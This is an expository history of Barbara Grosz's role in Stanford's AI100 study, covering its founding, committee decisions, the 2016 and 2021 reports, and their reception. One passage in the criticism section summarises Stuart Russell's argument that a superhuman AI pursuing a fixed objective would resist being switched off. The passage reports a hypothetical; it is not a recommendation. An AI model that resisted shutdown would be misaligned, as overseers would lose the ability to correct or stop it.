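# Barbara Grosz and the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)

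## How the study was founded and what Grosz was asked to lead (2008–2015)

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University program that assesses the state of artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects on people and society. It began in December 2014 and is planned to last at least a century, with a new group of experts writing a report about every five years. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, conceived the study and funded it with his wife, Mary Horvitz. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard University, was the first chair of the committee that directs it and held that post when the first report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", came out in 2016.

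Grosz had worked for four decades on how computers can follow a conversation and share a task with people. According to *Barbara Grosz named dean of Radcliffe Institute*, a notice from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), she built some of the earliest computer dialogue systems and established the computational study of discourse (the way sentences connect in longer talk or text). Her later research produced formal models of collaboration, in which several agents, human or artificial, plan and act together. She told the Harvard Gazette in 2002 that the aim was for computers to be "team players" rather than unthinking servants. In 1993 she became the first woman to serve as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. According to her curriculum vitae, she held senior posts at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute for Advanced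 Study for ten years, as dean of science from 2001 and then as interim dean and dean until 2011. She set up a science program there that brought in groups of researchers from different disciplines.

### The 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures

AI100 grew out of a much shorter project, the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures. Horvitz commissioned the panel in 2008, when he was president of the AAAI, and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. Grosz and Stone (2018) write in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* that Horvitz meant it largely as a reflection within the field. AAAI asked the panel when major successes in AI might come, whether machines might match or surpass human intelligence, and whether people might lose control of them. It also asked about legal, ethical and economic effects, and about what researchers could do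 in advance, including guidelines for research and policies to constrain the behavior of autonomous systems.

The panel split into three groups, covering long-term concerns and control, nearer-term disruption, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and phone, members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the California conference center where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. The chairs liked the association with scientists taking responsibility for their work, but did not think the two situations were alike. The biologists had faced an urgent problem and a recent moratorium on research, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" (Horvitz and Selman, 2009, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*).

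The panel was skeptical that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent successors, or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. Members still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do, and some wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could estimate its likelihood. The nearer-term group recommended research on privacy, on malicious software that could learn about its victims, and on collaboration between people and machines, including systems that could explain their reasoning and pass control smoothly to a person. The third group discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage, and the consequences of machines displaying feelings they do not have.

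Grosz, whose own subject was collaboration, was one of the 25 panel members listed by AAAI. Another was Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, who later chaired the group that wrote the first AI100 report. Grosz's contribution is harder to establish. She is not among the 19 attendees named in the caption to the group photograph from Asilomar, and she was not one of the speakers when the panel presented its work at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in July 2009. She may well have taken part in the months of correspondence, but Horvitz and Selman do not attribute findings to individual members.

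Grosz and Stone recall "many positive responses" to the panel and treat them as the impetus for AI100. Press coverage was more pessimistic than the panel had been. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man" among the coverage. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalls that the panel generally felt developments needed careful study but no urgent action. Five years later, Selman found that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work.

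### Horvitz's framing memo and the move to Stanford

Horvitz concluded from the panel that many of its questions were too large for a single study. *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), known as the framing memo, proposes a program lasting a hundred years, with an archive on which each new group could build. According to the memo, Horvitz approached colleagues at Stanford in early 2014. The university accepted the proposal that June. The *New York Times* report of the launch, quoted at length in apicciano's *Microsoft Executive to Fund Study to Examine Effects of Artificial Intelligence!*, dates his approach to Stanford's president, John Hennessy, to 2013. The memo is the better source for the date because Horvitz wrote it, though an informal conversation in 2013 would fit both accounts.

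Horvitz wanted a university to host the study because universities last a long time. Stanford had a long history in AI research and strong departments in law, medicine, ethics, psychology and neuroscience, and Horvitz had studied there. Russ Altman, a Stanford professor of bioengineering and computer science who had been a fellow student of Horvitz's, said in the launch announcement that nobody could say what AI would mean in 50 or 70 years, but it was "a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around".

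The memo lists 18 sample topics that the study might examine, including privacy, democracy, law, warfare, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Horvitz gave the missed benefits of AI at least as much weight as its dangers. He argued that slow adoption of useful systems in fields such as healthcare was already causing deaths, and that the harm from such delays would probably continue to outweigh the concerns some people had voiced. The topics also include loss of control of AI. Horvitz thought research could either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or help to prevent them, and that anxieties needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted".

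The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on keeping highly capable AI under control, noted in MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) that two of the study's 18 topics amounted to its own research problem, but that there was no word on when anyone would study it with AI100 money. The blogger Jack Vaughan (2014) was more worried about the people than the topics. He suspected that Horvitz had started with an optimistic thesis, and after a quick search found only one committee member who seemed ready to accept that AI had potential downsides. A quick search is thin evidence about seven people's views, but four of the seven had sat on the 2008–09 panel, which had been confident that radical outcomes were unlikely.

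### Who founded it, and where Grosz came in

Stanford's launch announcement, reprinted in domain-b's *Stanford to host 100-year study on artificial intelligence* (2015), calls AI100 the "brainchild" of Horvitz and says that Horvitz and Altman together formed the first Standing Committee, the rotating group that directs the study. It had seven members:

| Member | Position at the launch | On the 2008–09 panel? |
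|---|---|---|
| Barbara Grosz | Professor of natural sciences, Harvard; specialist in collaborative systems | Yes |
| Alan Mackworth | Professor of computer science, University of British Columbia | Yes |
| Tom Mitchell | Chair of the machine learning department, Carnegie Mellon University | Yes |
| Deirdre Mulligan | Lawyer and professor in the School of Information, University of California, Berkeley | No |
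| Yoav Shoham | Professor of computer science, Stanford | No |
| Eric Horvitz | Managing director, Microsoft Research; member ex officio | Yes |
| Russ Altman | Professor of bioengineering and computer science, Stanford; faculty director and member ex officio | No |

The announcement does not mention a chair, and early reports gave conflicting accounts of who would lead the study. Vaughan wrote that Horvitz was leading the committee with Altman. In the trade press, Schaffhauser's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* said that Altman would guide the first efforts. The student newspaper, The Stanford Daily, first named Horvitz as leader, but the corrected version of its article, *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015), identifies Grosz as chair. The correction also clarifies that Horvitz brought the idea to Hennessy, who supported it; they did not come up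 with it together.

In their later account, Grosz and Stone also credit Horvitz with the design, and they call Grosz "Inaugural Chair", never a founder. The Computing Research Association's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written by a member of the first report's panel, traces the launch to Horvitz's inspiration. UBC News' *Computer science professor helps launch 100-year study on Artificial Intelligence* describes seven experts as helping to launch the study, which is accurate about the committee's first months but not about where the idea came from.

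Grosz's only documented part in the study before its launch was her seat on the 2008–09 panel. Horvitz does not mention her in the framing memo, and neither the memo nor the launch announcement records who offered her the chair, when, or why. Her background suggests why she was chosen, but this is an inference. The announcement contains her first public statement about the project. She hoped the study would draw attention to designing AI "to work with and for people", and would move public discussion away from "the extremes" toward positions that took account of social values, human cognitive capacities and what AI could do.

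By then Horvitz and Stanford had settled the study's purpose, host institution, funding and the interval between reports. Grosz and her colleagues still had to decide what the first report would be about and who would write it. They did not have to follow the list of topics, since Horvitz told The Stanford Daily that it was an initial framing and might change.

### How the parts fit together

A gift from Eric and Mary Horvitz funded the study. Horvitz's 2016 slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describe it as endowed to continue for as long as Stanford exists. Besides being a donor, Eric Horvitz was behind the founding document and served on the committee. *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), AI100's second report, lists his years of service as 2015 to 2019.

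Under the framing memo, a Stanford faculty director, initially Altman, oversees administration and programs, while the Standing Committee oversees the study as a whole. For each report, the committee recruits a Study Panel, a separate group of experts, and may give it written instructions, known as the charge. The panel spends about a year assessing how AI is advancing and affecting people, then presents its findings and recommendations publicly. The committee then takes the findings to the people and organizations that might use them, and Stanford keeps the reports and related papers in a digital archive. A new report is due about every five years.

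Grosz's committee could choose the subject and the authors, but the Study Panel wrote the conclusions, and she was not on the first panel.

### Grosz presents the project to the field

Grosz introduced AI100 to other AI researchers at the 2015 IJCAI conference. Her slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the 2008–09 panel and then show all 18 topics from what she called the donors' framing memo. She expanded on six of them: the areas where AI could do the most good, the obstacles to putting working systems into use, ethics, collaboration between people and machines, the safety of autonomous systems, and communication with the public.

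Much of the wording on these slides comes from Horvitz. Grosz's own emphasis is clearest in the comments she added on collaboration. She told the audience that combining human and computer skills was "fundamentally much harder" than coordinating a team of computer systems alone, and that it would take empirical work and help from other disciplines as well as technical advances. Similarly, she said that guaranteeing the behavior of a system that interacts with people is much harder than doing so for a closed system. Loss of control, a separate topic in the memo, had no slide of its own. She raised it under communication, asking, as Horvitz had, whether anxiety about it might slow useful applications or even shut down important research.

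Grosz described the schedule as a "syncopated timeline" in which a Standing Committee begins work, a Study Panel follows, and a renewed committee takes over before the next panel starts. The sequence runs to 2115. She also said a panel's designers could focus it on short-term technology or on the science behind longer-term advances, and could organize its work around areas of life such as healthcare, education, work, transportation, sustainability, government, or public safety and defense.

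She then had the audience work in six groups, each with a different task and a real-world setting of its choice. One had to name an AI capability that should already be in use in healthcare, transportation or sustainability, along with a barrier to its adoption. Another had to identify a costly or catastrophic outcome of deployed AI and suggest how the field could make it less likely. Grosz closed by inviting researchers to email ideas for future Study Panels.

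Starting from settings like these directs attention to specialized AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, such as driving a car or reading medical scans. People can use a general-purpose AI system for many different tasks without rebuilding it. Grosz and Stone later described the distinction slightly differently, as one between methods tailored to particular applications and a capability that could go into any device to make it more intelligent.

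## How Grosz's committee shaped the 2016 report, and what it said

When AI100 began, the Standing Committee expected to have several years to bring in experts from the social sciences and humanities, choose a subject for its first report and recruit a panel. Members changed their minds within months because AI was entering daily life, and public interest in it was growing, too quickly for what Grosz and Stone later called "such a leisurely pace". The committee first met in 2015, according to Stanford News' *Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030* (2016), and had written its instructions by that August. The Study Panel started work in mid-fall, and the report came out on September 1, 2016.

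The committee recruited Peter Stone, who had worked on autonomous vehicles and traffic control at the University of Texas since 2003, to chair the panel. Stone and the committee then chose the other 16 members. Thirteen of the 17 worked at universities. The other four were Rodney Brooks of Rethink Robotics, Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, Ece Kamar of Microsoft Research and Astro Teller of X, Google's laboratory for experimental projects. Most members were AI researchers, but the panel also included specialists in law, economics and public policy. Grosz and Stone concede that the rush left the panel less varied by field and region than they had wanted.

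### Choosing the subject

The committee considered surveying the whole field, one subfield at a time, or focusing on a single technology, such as machine learning, or a single area of use, such as healthcare. It chose "AI and Life in 2030" instead because the various uses of AI would affect people together, and alongside other changes in society. In The Daily Texan's *UT professor leads first panel for 100 year artificial intelligence study* (2016), Grosz said the committee did not want "single-focus isolated topics" and preferred to place them "in the world because that's where you really see the impact happening".

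Members then narrowed the subject to large cities, because most people live in them and because many AI technologies were likely to affect the same people there. They narrowed it further to a typical North American city, because cities around the world differ too much for one panel to cover in the time available. They still expected the findings to be useful elsewhere, and planned to give later studies a wider international scope.

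The focus on city life also ruled out military uses of AI, though Horvitz's framing memo and Grosz's 2015 slides had both listed military topics. In the preface to AI100's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), the committee presented this as a consequence of the setting and said it did not mean to minimize the importance of monitoring AI in warfare. The boundary is reasonable for a study of daily life, but the committee had picked the setting and so was responsible for what it left out. The report's section on public safety and security covers police, borders and airports. Grosz and Stone later wrote that the committee expected future panels to consider military uses.

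### The charge to the panel

All seven committee members signed the instructions, which Stanford has archived as Grosz, Altman and colleagues (2015), *Charge of the AI100 Standing Committee to the 2015-2016 Study Panel*. Grosz's name comes first, which fits her position as chair, and the other six follow alphabetically. The order does not show how much of the text she wrote.

According to Grosz and Stone, the charge asked the panel to:

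- identify advances in AI that were possible over the next 15 years, and how they might affect daily life in cities;
- specify the scientific, engineering, policy and legal work needed to achieve them;
- consider what people could do to steer the results toward the good of society;
- deliberate on the design, ethical and policy challenges.

The panel also had to examine how AI technologies would depend on and interact with one another, so its report could not be a set of unconnected chapters on subfields.

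The committee expected AI to affect work, transportation, healthcare, the environment, urban planning, public safety, community life, government, personal relationships and how people see themselves. It warned that "surprises are also likely". These might come from unanticipated abilities or from the disruptive effects of expected advances.

The panel added education, entertainment and home robots to this list, and gave no separate section to the environment, urban planning or self-perception. Grosz's committee had set the place and date, but the panel decided which parts of city life to study.

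### Writing the report

With no earlier AI100 report to follow, the panel began with online brainstorming sessions. Members narrowed their list of topics to the areas where AI seemed most likely to affect city life by 2030. In February 2016 they met at the AAAI conference and spent a full day drafting sections, which they revised several times for general readers. An editor, Kerry Tremain, helped with the later drafts.

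By June the panel had a summary ready for a meeting on AI between Stanford and the White House. *Interim Executive Summary of Study Panel Report* (Stone, 2016) listed the same eight domains as the final version. The panel met in person for the last time at the IJCAI conference in July, where it chose the main messages to print in the report's margins. Grosz and Stone date this meeting to IJCAI 2017, but this must be a mistake for 2016, because the report came out with those messages in September 2016.

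During the writing, Grosz carried views between the committee and the panel. In its acknowledgments, the panel thanked her for "mediating between two large, very passionate committees", but did not record what the two groups disagreed about. It also thanked the Standing Committee as a whole for "valuable input". The official citation (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) lists the 17 panel members, but not Grosz, as authors. Her influence on the report is therefore clearest in the decisions made before drafting began, about its subject, its schedule and who would write it.

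### Three levels of detail and eight domains

The report runs to about 28,000 words and has three levels of detail: an executive summary, an overview of about five pages, and the full text. The committee wrote it for the general public, industry, governments and AI researchers. For each domain, the committee looked back about 15 years, to 2000, and forward 15 years, to 2030, and named the main difficulty that AI faced.

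| Domain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Transportation; home and service robots | Making hardware that is safe and reliable |
| Healthcare; education | Getting systems to work smoothly with human experts |
| Low-resource communities; public safety and security | Gaining the public's trust |
| Employment and workplace | Overcoming people's fear of being pushed aside |
| Entertainment | The risk that people will spend less time with one another |

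Grosz and Stone write that the authors deliberately gave little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. As a result, the report's forecasts differ a good deal between domains.

The panel was most confident about transportation. In 2004, no team finished a self-driving race that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in the desert. By 2016, Google's cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles, and Tesla had added a partial self-driving feature to its customers' cars through a software update. The panel predicted that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace" and cited a forecast of wide adoption by 2020. It also expected city residents to own fewer cars and live farther from work. It had doubts about cars that still need a human to take over, because drivers who trust the car pay less attention to the road. A recent fatal crash had highlighted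 this problem.

The forecast was less consistent on traffic. In the overview, the panel wrote that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. In the full section, it wrote more cautiously that shared vehicles might reduce the total distance driven, but that cars driving empty and people's willingness to travel farther might increase it.

**Home and service robots.** The first commercial home robot, the Trilobite vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2001, and the much cheaper Roomba followed a year later. There were 16 million Roombas by 2016, but the many other home robots people had expected had not appeared. Stairs were still an obstacle, hardware was hard to build, and few applications appealed to enough buyers. By 2030 the panel expected robots to deliver packages, clean offices and improve security. It thought cost and mechanical reliability would limit them to narrow jobs "for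 the foreseeable future", although research on robot arms might find uses in the home around 2025.

**Healthcare.** Hospitals and personal devices were collecting far more data than in 2000, and surgeons were using the da Vinci robotic system in nearly 750,000 procedures a year. Much of the data went unused, which the panel blamed on badly designed electronic records, outdated rules, slow approval of diagnostic software, and privacy requirements that kept data from the systems that could use it. If those obstacles were removed and clinicians came to trust the technology, doctors in 2030 might supervise an automated system as it recorded symptoms and matched them to diseases. Within 15 years, the panel expected systems that sort scans by urgency or give a second opinion, but not fully automated radiology. It also predicted an "explosion" of cheap sensors to help older people at home.

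**Policing and public safety.** Surveillance cameras were better at helping to solve crimes than at preventing them, partly because nobody had time to watch all the video. Many police departments had begun using software to predict where crime would happen. The panel forecast that by 2030 a typical city would rely heavily on AI for camera and drone surveillance, fraud detection and predictive policing. It acknowledged that such tools might target innocent people or build in existing prejudices, but argued that careful use could reduce human bias. Its reason, given in the section on low-resource communities, was that programs are easier to audit than people. That argument depends on outsiders getting access to the programs, and the panel's own policy chapter describes legal obstacles to such access.

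**Employment.** The panel found it hard to separate AI's effects on jobs up to 2016 from those of recession, globalization and ordinary software. Digital technology had so far hurt workers with mid-level skills, such as travel agents, more than the most or least skilled. In the near term, AI would probably "replace tasks rather than jobs", as it had already done with some of the document work of first-year lawyers, though the panel expected it to take over some whole jobs, such as driving taxis and trucks. The panel called the loss of all human jobs within a generation highly unlikely. In the longer term, however, it thought most people might find that their labor no longer paid for an acceptable standard of living, and it raised the possibility of a guaranteed basic income. It treated this prospect as a political question that people should already begin to debate.

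The forecasts for the other domains were more modest. AI tutors would spread in schools if there was better evidence that they worked, but they would not replace teachers. Cities could extend projects such as predicting which children were at risk of lead poisoning, if funders supported research with no commercial return. Entertainment would become more personalized and easier for amateurs to make, and media companies might gain control over which ideas each person saw.

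### Specialized AI and the question of extreme risk

The panel's central argument was that progress in AI had come from specialized systems. Self-driving cars and speech recognition drew on some of the same research, but each had taken years of careful, separate work. The panel found no existing system it would call general-purpose, so success in one domain did not show that success in another was close. Stone told The Daily Texan that the biggest misconception about AI was that a single intelligence could "just be sprinkled on any application to make it smarter". He gave the example that building a self-driving car does not bring a laundry-folding robot any closer.

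This argument was a description of AI in 2016 and also the basis for the forecasts. If every new ability takes years of separate work, change should arrive gradually and at different speeds. The panel did allow that small technical improvements could occasionally lead to "game-changing applications". Its definition of intelligence also treated generality as a matter of degree: a calculator and a human brain lie on the same spectrum and differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality. Even so, none of its forecasts for 2030 included a general-purpose system. On research methods, the panel expected some older approaches to return as people ran into the "inevitable limitations" of relying on deep learning alone. (Deep learning trains networks of simple connected units on large amounts of data.)

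The panel wrote that it "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with long-term goals and intentions of their own, and nobody was likely to in the near future. "Imminent" and "near future" limit the claim to roughly the period of the study. In the overview, the panel made the broader claim that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible", but did not argue for it. No section of the report examines how people might lose control of an AI system, although the framing memo had raised the question.

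The panel worried more about people misusing AI and about the effects of fearing it. It warned that a society that viewed AI mainly with suspicion would slow its development or drive it underground, hindering work on making it safe. Horvitz featured the statement about imminent threats prominently in his December 2016 slides, under the heading "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'". Grosz did not write the statement, but two years later she and Stone expressed a similar view under their own names, calling general-purpose AI "science fiction".

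### Advice to governments

The first of the panel's three policy recommendations was for every level of government to acquire technical expertise in AI. The panel argued that without this expertise, officials might block a useful system because they could not judge its safety, or approve a dangerous one because they took a company's word that it was safe.

The second recommendation was to remove obstacles to outside research on whether AI systems are fair, secure and respectful of privacy. The main concern was two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids people to bypass software locks. Neither made clear whether academics and journalists could take a company's system apart to see how it worked. The third was to increase public and private funding for interdisciplinary research on AI's effects on society.

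Its advice on regulation was more cautious. The panel agreed that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. It preferred rules for each industry, written by officials who understood the technology. The United States already regulated this way, with the Food and Drug Administration overseeing medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration overseeing drones. In the overview, the panel wrote that "at least sixteen" agencies were involved, a figure Stanford News repeated. But the full chapter describes 16 *sectors* of critical infrastructure, and its footnote divides them among nine departments and agencies.

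The panel took its model of good regulation from research on privacy law in the United States and four European countries. The research found that strict, detailed rules in France and Spain had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, broader goals backed by transparency requirements and real enforcement had led companies to hire privacy staff and take more responsibility. Deirdre Mulligan, a member of Grosz's committee, co-wrote that research, so the committee's ideas could reach the report through its members' own work as well as through the charge.

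The panel warned against bad regulation more sharply in a short margin note than in the main text of the overview. In the main text, it wrote that "inappropriate regulatory activity" would be a tragic mistake and that poorly informed rules that stifled innovation would be "counterproductive". In the margin, it called those poorly informed rules the tragic mistake. The panel was not arguing against all regulation in either version. It expected existing rules to need changes, particularly on who is liable when an AI system causes harm that its designers could not have foreseen.

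### What Grosz said at the release

In her public statements, Grosz discussed how people should approach AI and left the forecasts to the panel. In Harvard SEAS's *Artificial Intelligence in 2030*, she said it was time to consider AI's "design, ethical and policy challenges", because doing so early would produce better systems and more suitable policies. She told Stanford News that AI could be "reliable and broadly beneficial", and that openness about the difficulties of designing and deploying it would build trust and prevent "unjustified fear and suspicion". The panel had also warned against fear and suspicion, but Grosz's remedy was for developers to be open about these difficulties.

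In both announcements, Grosz hoped the report would start "a century-long conversation" about using AI to improve people's lives. She told The Daily Texan that nobody could foresee the next 50 years, much less a whole century. Still, she thought people could count on any future technology having a scientific basis and raising social and ethical problems, and she wanted the study to bring together the people who would have to deal with those problems.

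## How the first report was received and what the study changed (2016–2021)

The *New York Times* covered the report on the day it came out, in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Markoff, 2016). The article was mainly about a group that Alphabet, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft were setting up to agree on ethical standards for AI, partly out of concern that regulators might step in first. Markoff cited the Stanford report to show why the companies' effort mattered, and noted that Horvitz, who funded the study, was taking part in the industry talks.

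Markoff wrote that the panel thought it would be "impossible to regulate A.I." The panel had written only that regulating AI in general would be misguided, and Stone drew the distinction in the same article, saying "there is a right way and a wrong way". MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Code of Ethics for Smart Machines* criticized the panel for leaving the ethical questions to government but giving lawmakers little concrete guidance. That criticism is fair, since the panel mainly asked for expertise, research access and funding, and proposed few specific rules. Adrian Colyer, who reviews computing research on a blog, wrote that announcing a hundred-year study took "a certain chutzpah", but thought 2030 was close enough to imagine.

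### Claims of influence

In their 2018 retrospective, Grosz and Stone listed further coverage by the *Christian Science Monitor*, NPR, the BBC and CBC radio. They also made larger claims for the report, most of which are supported only by their own account.

They wrote that it "helped shape" a White House science office's workshops on AI and the government reports that followed. The dates make the claim about the workshops doubtful. According to ExecutiveGov's *Ed Felten*, a news item about the official who announced them, the White House scheduled four workshops between May 24 and July 7, 2016. On September 6, five days after the AI100 report came out, Felten and Lyons (2016) wrote that five events had taken place "over the past months". Panel members may have influenced the discussions in person, or through the summary they prepared for a White House meeting that June, but the finished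 report came out too late to influence them.

The panel's report could still have influenced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which the White House released on October 12. Like the panel, the council expected rapid progress in specialized AI, thought broad human-level intelligence very unlikely within 20 years, and wanted officials to begin with the rules that already applied to each product. This agreement is weak evidence of influence, however, because the council had other sources. Its covering letter credits the workshops and 161 responses to a public request for comments.

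The evidence from Finland is somewhat better. Grosz and Stone reported that Prime Minister Juha Sipilä invited Stone to speak in February 2017, when Sipilä announced a national AI strategy. They cited a Finnish government web page for the speech. The invitation shows that the government was interested in Stone's views, but not that the report changed its strategy.

Grosz and Stone gave no details about the requests to translate the report into several languages or about its use in AI classes. In the preface to the 2021 report, AI100 added that the first report had influenced government advisory boards in several countries, but did not name them. The preface links to the 2018 retrospective.

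*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) recommended the AI100 report as a thorough review of the state of the art and described its own plan as building on and extending the report.

### Criticisms and replies

Some readers, whom Grosz and Stone did not name, told them that the panel represented too few regions and disciplines. Only three of its 17 members worked outside the United States, in Canada, India and Israel. Grosz and Stone agreed with the criticism and blamed the compressed schedule. They said the committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities and was designing "a more inclusive planning and reporting process".

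Grosz and Stone again cited lack of time to defend the study's focus on North America, and they promised that later studies would have a wider scope. Lack of time explains why the committee limited the study to one region, but not why it chose North America. The makeup of the panel is a likely practical reason, though Grosz and Stone did not give it.

The committee had attributed the omission of military uses to its focus on city life. Markoff reported that the authors also said military AI was outside their expertise. The committee could have recruited people with that expertise, so this reason raises the complaint about the panel again. Grosz and Stone replied that future panels should take up the subject.

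**Severe and long-term risk.** Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, directs a research center on keeping AI compatible with human interests. In an October 2019 article, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he criticized the panel's statement that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". He wrote that he knew of no earlier case in which serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He compared the statement to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

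Russell objected that the panel offered "no arguments or evidence whatever", and he suspected that the real motive was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against perceived attacks. He argued that AI was a concern because people build systems to pursue fixed objectives that they cannot specify completely. A system with superhuman abilities could do great harm by pursuing the wrong goal, and would resist being switched off because that would stop it from reaching the goal.

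He is right that the panel gave no argument for the sentence, but he overstated its claim. The panel wrote "probably" and was describing robots like those in films. The view was also less unusual than he suggested. Three years earlier, Dafoe and Russell had disputed a survey of AI researchers by Oren Etzioni, a member of the AI100 panel, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They remarked that the survey's headline could have been that 75 percent of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable, which implies that about a quarter did not. However, those were survey answers, not a published statement by a panel of experts.

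Russell's argument about timing also applies to the panel's more careful statement that AI was not an "imminent" threat. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. When to start work on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. The panel could therefore have been correct that no threat was imminent but wrong to leave the subject out.

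When Markoff asked about the "singularity", the idea that machines might become more intelligent than people and possibly threaten them, Stone told him, "It was a conscious decision not to give credence to this in the report". Grosz and Stone did not discuss the disputed sentence in their retrospective, which came out before Russell's article.

### The 2018 retrospective

*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a leading computing society, published Grosz and Stone's article in December 2018. They justified the study with the philosopher J. H. Moor's observation that people in ethical arguments usually agree about values and disagree about the facts. The report was meant to supply facts about AI. The criticism of the panel's makeup exposes a weakness in this approach, because the relevant facts include what judges, nurses or social workers do with a computer's prediction, and AI researchers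 are not the main experts on that.

Grosz and Stone wrote that the report's "impact over time remains to be seen" and that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They returned to Stone's example of the car and the laundry to explain why people misjudge machines. People can do both tasks, so they tend to assume that a machine that does one will soon do the other.

The statement is about what existed in 2018 and, unlike the sentence Russell attacked, does not rule out general-purpose AI in the future. But it encouraged readers to treat the subject as fiction, and Grosz made it under her own name, whereas the panel alone was responsible for the 2016 wording.

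### The AI Index

Because AI changes quickly and the study's reports come five years apart, AI100 started the AI Index, which collects data each year on the volume of AI activity, technical progress and effects on society. The first edition came out in December 2017. Yoav Shoham, a member of Grosz's original committee, was the Index's founding director.

Grosz and Stone listed seven members of the Index's first steering committee, and Grosz was not among them. She may have had some influence through the AI100 Standing Committee, which gave advice. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) lists her on the steering committee and describes the Index as "conceived within" AI100. By then the Index was an independent initiative at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

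The Index also provided figures for later Study Panels. For example, the 2021 panel used it to report that researchers could train image-recognition programs on a standard collection of photographs 100 times faster than three years earlier.

### The 2019 workshops

The Standing Committee responded to criticism of the first report by inviting researchers around the world to propose workshops. It received more than 100 proposals and funded two workshops, both held in 2019. The committee wanted anthropologists, historians, philosophers, sociologists and others to help define the problems before the next panel began writing.

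"Prediction in Practice" examined software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Workshop participants studied four uses of prediction by public institutions: deciding whether to hold defendants before trial, screening reports to child protection services, setting school start times, and identifying patients at high risk of infection. They concluded that such systems need outside regulation, and suggested giving them expiration dates because a system trained on old data becomes less reliable as society changes. The 2016 panel had emphasized that prediction tools could reduce human bias, while the workshop gave more attention to how officials interpret predictions and fit them into their existing work.

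"Coding Caring" dealt with AI in the care of people who are ill, old or disabled. Its participants saw a use for devices that remind patients to take medicine, but argued that designers cannot turn care into a list of tasks for a machine. They wanted the technology to support relationships between patients and caregivers without replacing them. Karen Levy, an organizer of the prediction workshop, and Morgan Currie, an organizer of the care workshop, joined the 2021 Study Panel.

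### The succession from Grosz to Stone

Stone succeeded Grosz as chair of the Standing Committee, but the exact date is unclear. Grosz was chair when the first report came out in September 2016. The author note in the 2018 retrospective says she "was Inaugural Chair", which suggests she had stepped down by then, though it identifies Stone only as chair of the first Study Panel. By September 2021, AI100 listed Stone as committee chair and Grosz as an ordinary member.

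The committee had grown from seven members to 13, and only Grosz and the faculty director, Russ Altman, remained from the original group. Shoham and Deirdre Mulligan left in 2017, Tom Mitchell and Alan Mackworth in 2018, and Horvitz in 2019. Newer members included the sociologist Judy Wajcman and the philosopher Patrick Lin.

Grosz's part in these reforms is hard to separate from her colleagues'. She publicly acknowledged the first panel's shortcomings, described the committee's expansion as it was happening, and was still a member when the second report appeared. But AI100 credits the committee as a whole with the workshops and the new charge. It credits Horvitz with the reasoning behind one important change, a fixed set of questions for every panel. He had observed that it takes at least two points to define a line.

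### The second report

The committee recruited Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, to chair the second Study Panel. AI100 dates the panel's charge to the summer of 2019 in the preface to the panel's report, but labels the charge document as the 2020 charge. The panel started work in mid-fall 2020, could not meet in person because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021.

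The second panel, like the first, had 17 members. Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was the only person to serve on both. The new panel covered more disciplines, with members trained in philosophy, psychology and sociology. Its geographic range grew less. Five members worked at institutions outside the United States, up from three, and all five were in Britain, Canada, Japan or Australia.

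The committee asked the panel to answer 12 standing questions, which later panels could answer again:

1. Which pictures reflect important progress in AI and its influence?
2. What are the most important advances?
3. What are the most inspiring open challenges?
4. How much have researchers learned about human intelligence?
5. What are the prospects for more general AI?
6. How has public feeling about AI changed, and how should experts inform people?
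7. How should governments ensure that AI is developed and used responsibly?
8. What should universities and companies each contribute?
9. What are the most promising opportunities?
10. What are the most pressing dangers?
11. How has AI affected social and economic relationships?
12. Does building human ways of thinking into AI work as a long-term engineering strategy?

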